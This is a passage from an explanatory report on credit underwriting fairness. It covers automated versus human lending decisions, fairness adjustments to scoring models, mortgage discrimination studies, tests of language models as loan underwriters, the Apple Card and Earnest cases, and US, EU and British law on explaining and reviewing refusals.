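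In consumer lending, the best evidence favours automated underwriting, in which an algorithm assesses an application and decides whether to lend and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that compared automated and human underwriting of car loans. The automated process produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. Human underwriters did about as well on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, for which borrowers might most want a person's judgement.

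Some of the difference probably reflects the underwriters' incentives. The machine's advantage was larger around thresholds where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. For instance, an underwriter whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a reason to approve an applicant who just misses the limit. The researchers' slides, also called *Rise of the Machines*, cite earlier evidence that loan officers manipulate information to get applications approved, but also evidence that people can consider finer details when a credit file is thin.

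A Chinese company that lends to small businesses in Zhejiang province relied on human decisions until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Loan officers then made the decisions with the AI's recommendations in front of them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. According to a *Discussion* of the study, the officers' written comments covered matters such as business prospects, family support and the reasons for a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem.

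How a lender asks its staff to use an algorithm may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations rather than accept them automatically. The university was publicising its own research, but the finding fits the Chinese result.

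A lender can find out whether overrides work when officers approve applicants, because it sees who repays. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants below the cut-off and 16 of them default. That 8% default rate is well below the break-even rate of 11.8%, so the loans made money overall. But if officers refuse 200 applicants above the cut-off, the lender never learns how many would have repaid. It can still check whether officers make exceptions more often for one group than for another, and it should if it wants to know whether discretion is fair.

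### Looking for a model with a smaller gap

Treating groups more equally doesn't always make predictions less accurate, though managers often assume it does. Many different models can predict repayment about equally well. Hurlin and colleagues' two decision trees, for example, had similar accuracy, but only one passed every fairness test.

A lender can search for such models. It first decides how much performance it would give up, such as 1% of profit. It then builds many candidates by changing the data, the settings or the training method, and tests each one on applications it has set aside. It discards any candidate that another beats on both profit and fairness, and chooses from the rest. It then needs to test its choice on fresh applications, because the best of 200 candidates may have a small gap between groups partly by luck.

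The lender also has to compare candidate models at the cut-offs it would use. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that the usual fairness tests assess a model together with its cut-off, which may reflect how much risk the lender will accept or the state of the market. In the earlier two-group example, the approval ratio was 0.57 because the lender approved only high scorers. If it had approved the low scorers too, the ratio would have been 1 with the same scores. Lenders may also use the scores to set prices, so equal approval rates don't guarantee equal treatment.

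One way to produce candidates is reweighing, which makes some past loans count for more than others when the model learns. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is

weight = number expected if repayment were unrelated to group ÷ actual number

Suppose the lender has repayment records for all 2,000 people in the two-group example. Since 1,440 of them repaid, we would expect 720 people in each group to have repaid.

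| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 720 ÷ 780 = 0.92 | 720 ÷ 660 = 1.09 |
| Defaulted | 280 ÷ 220 = 1.27 | 280 ÷ 340 = 0.82 |

With these weights, both groups appear to repay 72% of the time, so the model gains less from using a postcode as a proxy for the group. But the weights don't change how often people really repay, so the new model may underestimate the risk in group B and overestimate it in group A, which would make it less well calibrated.

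*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* tested reweighing and two other methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The researcher used postcodes and surnames to identify a disadvantaged group, which made up 23% of the applicants. The study compared logistic regression with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the last, and with a neural network, which passes data through layers of adjustable weights.

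Two of the methods were more complex than reweighing. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's workings, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. Reject-option adjustment leaves the model unchanged but adjusts some decisions close to the cut-off. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted.

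| Model | Adjustment | AUC | Approval ratio | Gap in share of repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.734 | 0.67 | 16.5 points |
| Logistic regression | Reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 | 8.6 points |
| Gradient boosting | None | 0.783 | 0.61 | 19.3 points |
| Gradient boosting | Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 10.4 points |
| Neural network | None | 0.792 | 0.58 | 20.5 points |
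| Neural network | Reject option | 0.774 | 0.81 | 11.2 points |

Without adjustments, the more accurate models had lower approval ratios. Reweighing raised the ratio for logistic regression from 0.67 to 0.85 but lowered its AUC by 1.1 points, so the model would correctly order about 11 fewer of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers. A lender using unadjusted logistic regression could do even better by switching to adjusted gradient boosting, which outperforms its current model on every measure in the table.

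The study's figures are inconsistent. It reports that, outside the disadvantaged group, the logistic regression approved 17.1% of all applicants and 69.3% of those who would repay. But about 85% of applicants in the full sample repaid. If the repayment rate outside the disadvantaged group was similar, approving 69.3% of the repayers would mean approving at least 59% of all applicants outside that group. The reported approval rates for the two groups average about 16%, close to the overall default rate of 15.2%, so the study may have counted predicted defaults as approvals. In that case, the disadvantaged group was approved more often than the rest.

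The predicted probabilities look poor as well. The study measures them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. Lower is better. Giving every applicant a 15.2% chance of default would score

0.152 × 0.848 ≈ 0.129

All six models scored between 0.149 and 0.165, which is worse than making no distinction between applicants, although the study describes 0.162 as good calibration.

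It also says that no model used the applicant's group as an input, yet it lists a weight for group in the logistic regression. That weight would raise a member's odds of default by about 43%, whatever else was in the application. If the model did use group as an input, the lender might eliminate much of the gap by removing it.

The table therefore shows how a lender could compare models, but not how much a smaller gap would cost. Even with correct figures, it would describe only one lender in one market. The test sample included only about 900 people from the disadvantaged group, and some of the researcher's guesses about who belonged to that group would be wrong. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* handles this better by comparing models on several public datasets. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* also describes a 2022 comparison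 on credit data, in which the choice of fairness measure markedly affected profit and how many people got credit. A lender would have to run the search on its own applicants to learn what its trade-off is.

### Where lenders and borrowers agree

Lenders and borrowers both want accurate data. Distrust of data was the bankers' most common reason for limiting automated decisions, and many of the borrowers PwC surveyed shared this worry. But a wrong refusal matters far more to the applicant than to a lender with many other customers, so the lender has less reason to act quickly when an applicant disputes an entry in their file.

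Both also see some value in discretion. The Italian loan officers wanted room to use soft information, much like the small-business owners Abbas interviewed. However, lenders have most reason to make exceptions when doing so is profitable, which isn't always when applicants need them. The trade creditors with a slider changed limits most for little-known firms and for customers they were competing over. An applicant who needs an exception because they missed a payment while in hospital may not belong to either group.

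Lenders and applicants want different things from explanations. The most popular methods in the 2024 British survey measured how much each factor contributed to a prediction. These methods may help a lender answer a regulator, but applicants who want to know what to change often misread such explanations. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) describes workshops in which 12 people from the United States, Britain and Japan examined invented loan applications. They discussed the weight given to items such as the loan's purpose and the applicant's address, and what they would change to make the decisions fairer. Few lenders would want to publish those weights, since competitors could copy them and applicants could tailor their answers.

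The interests of lenders and borrowers differ most clearly at the cut-off for approving a loan. In the opening section's example, the lender did best to refuse 100 applicants who each had a 13% chance of default, although 87 of them would have repaid. A more accurate model might split them into 50 people with an 8% chance of default and 50 with an 18% chance. The lender would then approve the first 50 and expect to earn $12,800, and 46 people who would repay would get loans they would otherwise have been refused. The other 41 who would have repaid would still be refused, with worse scores than before.

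## Do real credit algorithms treat borrowers fairly?

In some American loan markets, Black and Hispanic borrowers have done better with automated lenders than with traditional ones, and in others they have done about the same. Most of the large studies come from the United States, where mortgage lenders have to report their applications to the government. These studies suggest that automation helps most when staff reject applicants for reasons unrelated to repayment. It helps much less when the groups' credit files differ, and a more accurate model can even widen the gap between groups.

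### How researchers look for unfair treatment

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 figures showing that American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home-purchase mortgages, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The groups may differ in income, debts and credit scores, so this gap alone doesn't show that lenders treated similar people differently. Researchers therefore compare approvals or interest rates among applicants with similar risk, usually with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

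*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that recorded risk explained most of the gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. At least some of that remainder came from risks that the researchers couldn't observe directly. A regression can therefore overstate discrimination if the lender knows relevant facts that the researcher doesn't. It can also understate discrimination if the researcher controls for a proxy for race, such as a postcode.

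Researchers can also compare default rates among approved borrowers. If a lender sets a stricter cut-off for one group, the people it barely approves from that group should default less often than those it barely approves from other groups. But researchers often see only the average default rate, which can be misleading, as in this invented example.

| | Safest borrowers | Borrowers just above the cut-off | Average default rate |
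|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 with a 2% chance of default | 100 with an 11% chance | 2.9% |
| Group B | 100 with a 2% chance of default | 900 with a 9% chance | 8.3% |

The lender approves people from group A with an 11% chance of default and refuses people from group B with the same risk, even though the averages make it seem more lenient towards group B.

Researchers can also submit matched applications, which are identical except for one trait, such as a name that people associate with Black or white Americans. This is the most direct way to find out whether the trait changes the decision, and it takes little effort when software makes the decision. But names also suggest social class, as Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench*, so a difference in decisions may not be about race alone. A credit algorithm that never reads names will also always pass a test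 that changes only the name, even if it adds points for living in a mostly white area.

The hardest problem is again that nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) dealt with this partly by checking whether people who had failed to get a mortgage kept up with their other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get a mortgage, defaults on other loans and on the mortgage were closely related.

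They also used the fact that American banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well the banks serve their local communities. Suppose a bank normally approves 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 default. Before an examination, it approves 1,050 from a similar pool, and 36 default. The 50 extra approvals led to six extra defaults, so the estimated default rate among people the bank would normally only just refuse is 12%. This method can't estimate the default rate for people far below the cut-off.

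### What mortgages cost

Fair pricing is easier to judge when the lender doesn't bear the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US government-sponsored companies, guarantee many mortgages and charge for the risk based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both but pay different rates, default risk is unlikely to be the reason.

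Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher mortgage rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. This was true both of loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and of loans insured by the government's Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The researchers estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

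Fintech lenders had similar gaps to other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They had smaller gaps on FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinance loans issued in 2018 and 2019.

These results are less favourable to fintechs than those in the 2019 draft of the same study, which reported less price discrimination by algorithms and suggested that removing face-to-face contact could reduce it. The draft also estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in fintechs' approvals.

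A lender that never sees its customers can still charge one group more than another. If its software quotes higher rates where people seem unlikely to compare offers, and minority borrowers have fewer lenders to choose from, those borrowers will pay more on average. The higher rates don't depend on their risk of default, so predicting default more accurately wouldn't help them.

*Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending* compared large banks, small banks, credit unions, fintechs and other lenders from 2018 to 2023, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers still consistently got less favourable terms than white borrowers. The public version of the mortgage data leaves out credit scores, so some of this gap may reflect differences in credit risk.

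### Who gains from a more accurate model

In the previous section's example, a more accurate model led a lender to approve reliable people it would otherwise have refused. A more accurate model can also lead a lender to refuse people it would otherwise have approved, and it may do so more often in one group than in another. Suppose an old model estimates an 11% chance of default for each of 100 people in each of two groups, and the lender approves anyone below 11.8%, the break-even rate from the opening section. A new model then distinguishes more finely between these people's risks.

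| | Old model | New model | Newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 people at 11% | 80 at 9%, 20 at 19% | 20 |
| Group B | 100 people at 11% | 50 at 9%, 50 at 13% | 50 |

The average risk in each group is still 11%, and neither model uses ethnicity. But group B loses more than twice as many approvals under the new model because more of its members turn out to be slightly too risky.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used American mortgage records to compare default predictions from a traditional model and from machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simulated credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between groups.

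Machine learning could have this effect by inferring people's race from other data, which the researchers call "triangulation", or by finding patterns in ordinary financial data that a simpler model misses, which they call "flexibility". Flexibility explained most of the effect, so removing proxies for race wouldn't prevent it. However, the researchers simulated the switch from one model to the other and did not observe lenders making it.

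Blattner and Nelson studied a different problem, which is that credit scores contain more random error for some groups than for others. They linked the credit records of 50 million people with property records, lender data and a marketing database that let them identify minority and low-income applicants. They measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted later defaults by mortgage applicants. Its AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used earlier, was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

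Blattner and Nelson tested two ways to narrow the gap in credit-score accuracy between minority borrowers and others. They built a separate model for each group, which American lenders can't normally do because it uses race, and they gave minority borrowers more weight when building the models. Neither made much difference, even with machine learning and hundreds of pieces of credit data. About half the gap came from differences in the credit files, such as a shorter history, fewer kinds of loan or past defaults. Much of the rest involved people with no recorded defaults, whose behaviour may be harder to predict.

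A noisy score hurts reliable people most, because the lender can't tell them apart from the rest of their group. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would cut the gaps in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to creditworthy people whom lenders now refuse. These estimates depend on a simplified model of lenders' decisions that leaves out interest rates. But the basic problem is hard to dispute, and it tends to perpetuate itself, since someone who can't get a loan can't build a longer credit record.

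### Pandemic loans that carried no risk

The best evidence for automation comes from a programme in which lenders didn't have to predict default. In 2020 the American government set up the Paycheck Protection Program to help small businesses through the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, the government guaranteed them in full, and a firm's payroll determined how much it could borrow. Lenders had no reason to avoid risky borrowers, but they got far more applications than they could handle and had to choose which firms to serve first.

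In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used names and locations to estimate the race of the owners behind 4.2 million of these loans. The results also held among owners who had stated their race.

| Type of lender | Share of its loans that went to Black-owned businesses |
|---|---|
| Small banks | 3.3% |
| Four largest banks | 6.2% |
| Fintech lenders | 26.5% |

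Fintechs made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses. Much of this difference arose because Black-owned firms were more likely to need small loans and to be in places with few banks, while fintechs could process small loans cheaply and didn't need a local branch. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech, but only 12.1 points more likely when the researchers compared firms of similar size, location and industry.

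Fintechs differ from banks in many ways, so the researchers also studied small banks that automated their processing partway through the programme. Compared with similar banks that didn't, these banks raised the share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%. Adjusting for the firms' characteristics reduced the increase to 4.3 points.

Black-owned firms may also have preferred to apply to fintechs. To check this, the researchers used about 280,000 applications to Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each one to a bank or a fintech roughly at random. Fintechs were equally likely to fund Black-owned firms and others. When Lendio sent the application to a bank, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that bank and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from any lender.

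Prejudice probably explains part of this. Black-owned firms relied on fintechs more in areas with more hostility towards Black people, which the researchers measured with data such as tests of bias and racist Google searches. Automation also increased banks' lending to Black-owned firms by more in those areas.

The study covers automated paperwork, such as checking a firm's payroll, so it can't show whether a credit algorithm would have scored these firms fairly. One of the five researchers also worked for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. But the Lendio results are hard to dismiss, and they show that loan officers' choices can keep people from getting a loan even when lending to them is completely safe.

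### Language models as underwriters

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can recommend decisions on loan applications, although they were not trained mainly to predict default. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave real mortgage applications to eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, varying the applicants' credit scores and stated race. On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to be approved at the same rate.

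The gap was wider for applicants with low scores. With GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the study, it was 13.3 percentage points for them and 8.5 points for applicants with average scores. Lenders wouldn't normally give a model an applicant's race, but the researchers also found gaps when they signalled race only through a name or a city. Real Black and white borrowers fell behind on their loans about equally often, so the models' stricter treatment of Black applicants would not have protected a lender.

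Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The instruction is easy to add, but later tests suggest that it doesn't work for every model.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in 2026. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and gave four small open models two versions of each. One version stated the original area's minority share and relative income. The other gave the figures for a nearby, mostly white area with a similar income level. The table shows how much higher each model's refusal rate was for the minority-area version, in percentage points, averaged across states and ethnic groups.

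| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

The largest single gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York with Llama-3.1-8B. No instruction helped with every model, and a general reminder about fair-lending law increased Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

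Mistral looks almost perfectly fair in the table, but its reasons for refusing applications differed by area. Among applications from Hispanic areas in New York that it refused in both versions, it listed "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the versions from white areas. An applicant can't act on that reason. The finance-trained Llama model cited credit history more often for minority areas in many of the comparisons, even though the applications contained no information about it.

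These results probably exaggerate what would happen at a lender. The models had no credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood, and a lender could leave out the minority share. The models were also small and no longer new by 2026, and the researchers did not use the prompt formats the models were trained on.

Tests that change only the applicant's name have found much less bias. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open models pairs of invented mortgage applications that included credit scores, and found no gap in approvals between Black and white names. The models still carried information about race internally, and the researchers could change decisions by artificially strengthening that information. A model that passes a name test might therefore become biased if a lender retrained it or changed its instructions.

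Morla and colleagues tested four models on hiring, lending and medical decisions, using names that suggested six combinations of race and sex. They found consistent differences between groups only in hiring, where the differences were small and names that suggested white men got the lowest scores. They also found that an earlier draft of their work had reported a disparity that wasn't there, because they had compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same model. If scores vary only at random, the spread across six groups will be about 2.25 times as large on average as the difference between two runs, just as six dice usually show a wider range than two. Other tests that make the same comparison will also find bias where there is none.

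Sometimes the bias favors minority applicants. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was 6 percentage points more likely to approve loans when the application gave a minority ethnicity. It mentioned ethnicity in its reasoning in only 1.7% of cases, so a lender that read the model's explanations would almost certainly have missed the bias.

Lenders have more use for language models as assistants that check documents, but these assistants can be biased too. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions that loan officers had asked. The best model scored 80.8%, with partial credit for incomplete answers. When asked which deposits in a bank statement could have come from abroad, the models picked 15.7% of deposits from people or companies with English names and 74.0% of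 deposits from those with non-English names.

Some of those names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, which is unusual on an American bank statement. When the same names were written in Latin letters, the figure was still 52.9%. A deposit from a sister in Ohio is domestic even if her name is Spanish. Treating it as foreign wouldn't necessarily lead to a refusal, but the applicant might have to produce extra documents and wait longer for the loan.

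### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

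The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. The department ran regressions on nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The bank that issued the card could also explain its decision on every individual who had complained to the department, with reasons such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

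Lenders assess the person who applies, but many of the couples believed that shared finances entitled them to equal limits. Often one spouse had a mortgage or several cards in their own name, while the other had a single card. The Apple Card also didn't let people add a spouse to their account, so each had to apply separately.

The department did criticise the bank's customer service. Staff couldn't explain the limits, and customers had to wait six months to appeal. The bank scrapped the waiting period after the complaints, and Apple began to explain on its website what information the bank considered. In 2020 the companies also launched a programme that gave some refused applicants steps to follow to get a card. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

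The investigation is good evidence that the bank didn't hold women to a stricter standard, though the report gives no approval rates or average limits by sex. But the investigation can't show that women and men had equal access to credit. The department says credit histories reflect past discrimination, and a regression that compares people with the same history doesn't measure the effect of that discrimination.

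### Earnest

The case of the student lender Earnest is more troubling, though no court has ruled on it. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that settled the case with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in July 2025, sets out the state's allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted no wrongdoing.

According to the state, until September 2017 Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. Two graduates with the same job, income and debts could get different scores because of how other students at their colleges had repaid. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, without considering whether they could repay.

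The allegations concern Earnest's staff as much as its software. Until 2018, staff could override the model without recording why, and they discussed one another's biases in internal messages. Earnest later designed another model partly to copy the results of this process. The state said Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups.

Some applicants were also given the wrong reasons for being refused. Staff had to choose reasons from a menu that lacked some of the factors the models used, such as those related to education, so they picked something else. An applicant whose college had lowered her score might have spent months trying to fix a problem she didn't have.

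Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models every year, keep records of each decision for four years and set up a team to oversee its algorithms. The Attorney General announced that Earnest will stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, but according to the state, it had already dropped both. The testing is the more important change, because a lender that runs no tests can't know how large its gaps in approvals are. The state didn't say in its allegations how large Earnest's gaps were.

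### When automation narrows the gap

Automation narrows gaps between groups when it removes decisions that staff were making badly, or makes it worthwhile to serve people whom lenders used to neglect. Both happened with the pandemic loans. There are signs of the same effect in mortgages. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. Lenders that automate may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that automation was the cause.

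Automated lending can widen gaps between groups when a better model predicts more risk for one group, as in Fuster and colleagues' simulation, or when software sets prices according to how likely borrowers are to shop around. A model that copies past decisions, as Earnest's allegedly did, keeps any gaps in those decisions. Whether a language model widens or narrows gaps depends on the model and its instructions, so a lender can't rely on a test of someone else's system.

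Even a perfectly consistent algorithm would leave most of the gap between Black and white mortgage refusal rates in place. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that the automated systems the government uses for mortgages don't consider race, yet are less likely to approve minority applicants, who tend to have lower credit scores and larger loans relative to their homes' value. In 2023 the gap was 10.8 percentage points. If unequal treatment accounts for at most 2 of those points, removing it would close less than a fifth of the gap, though this is a rough calculation because the two figures come from different sets of loans. The rest of the gap depends largely on people's savings, debts and credit records, which are the same whether a loan officer or an algorithm evaluates them.

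## What does the law entitle borrowers to expect?

A refused applicant's rights depend heavily on where she lives. American lenders must give her reasons, but no general federal law entitles her to have a person look at her application. In the European Union she can ask for an explanation and a human review. British law gives her a right to human review only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the refusal.

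In 2026, the US consumer bureau stopped treating unintended discrimination as a breach of the main federal credit law, and the EU postponed its rules for credit-scoring systems until December 2027. In November 2026, however, a new EU directive strengthened the right to human review.

### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so and the lender has another 30 to answer, so even someone who asks immediately could wait two months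 after applying to learn the reasons.

A lender that rejects an applicant can't just write that she failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons it gives must be factors it actually scored. It must disclose a main reason even if the applicant wouldn't see what that reason has to do with repayment. A lender that refuses someone largely because of an old Yahoo address therefore has to mention the email address.

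The commentary also describes how a lender can choose the reasons. One method is to compare the applicant's points for each item with the average for people who only just got approved. Suppose those people average 65 points for late payments, 25 for use of card limits, 25 for the age of their oldest account and 10 for recent applications. The applicant with 530 points is 30 below the average for late payments and 5 below for the age of her oldest account, and she matches it on the other two. In the opening section, the lender compared her points with the maximum, and her use of card limits came second. Under the commentary, a lender may use another method only if it gives substantially similar results, so the lender's list of reasons might not comply.

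The same duty applies when lenders use complex models. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) advised that lenders using AI can't rely on a standard checklist if its reasons don't accurately describe why they refused someone. Massachusetts later accused Earnest of doing much the same thing. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt specifically with complex algorithms, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025. It revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

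Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the regulation, so a lender still can't excuse a vague adverse action notice by saying its model is too hard to interpret. Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau issued a new circular on this point in May 2026. His description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular, so he may have confused the two.

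A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants check the data. If a report from a credit bureau or similar company contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant's rights over a rent record therefore depend on how the lender obtained it.

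In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Companies normally have a month to reply.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result, and that providing a complicated formula would not be enough.

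The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell applicants how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which some experiments suggest is more useful to applicants than a list of factors. If the company says details are trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't replace this weighing with a blanket exemption for trade secrets.

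British lenders have no general duty to list their specific reasons for refusing a consumer loan, but they must name the credit reference agency if they refused someone because of its data. If the decision was solely automated, the applicant can ask about the logic behind it, because Britain kept this part of the GDPR after leaving the EU. British courts can take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

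### A human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

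A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal, or by buying the score from another company. The Court dealt with the second possibility in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

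The Court ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, since the bureau would deny having made a decision and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The ruling makes a token human signature much less useful to a lender, but "draws strongly" is open to interpretation. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, but one that also considers income, bank records and a conversation with the applicant could argue that the score was just one factor.

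The EU's new consumer credit directive avoids much of this argument. It has applied since 20 November 2026 to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, though not to mortgages. Whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if it isn't solely automated, the applicant can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her without delay and inform her of any automated processing and her right to a human assessment.

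The directive doesn't set a minimum time for the review or require the lender to change its mind, so a reviewer could follow the procedure and add very little. The directive also bars European lenders from using data from social networks, such as an applicant's Facebook friends, in these assessments.

Britain, by contrast, loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the main changes took effect in February 2026. Companies no longer need one of Article 22's three exceptions unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They can generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

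These safeguards apply when there was "no meaningful human involvement". The employee in the earlier example had under two and a half minutes per appeal and couldn't overrule the system without permission, so their review probably wouldn't count. But a lender whose staff really consider each application doesn't owe applicants a second review under this law.

Supporters of the British change say the old rules discouraged useful automation. Critics object that the change puts more of the burden on individuals, who have to challenge a decision after it is made. For an ordinary loan, the practical difference is probably small, because lenders could already argue that automation was necessary for the contract.

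American federal law gives applicants no equivalent right to have a person review their applications. They can still ask the lender to reconsider and can dispute their credit reports.

### Freedom from discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender sets a higher cut-off for women. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can also be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended this.

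An American disparate-impact case traditionally has three steps. Take the lender that added 20 points for an eastern postcode, and so approved 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of the other. The challenger first shows the gap and traces it to the postcode rule. The lender must then show that the rule serves a legitimate business need, perhaps with records of lower default rates in the east. The challenger can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

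Lenders might replace the postcode with each applicant's record of paying rent. But according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can also serve as proxies.

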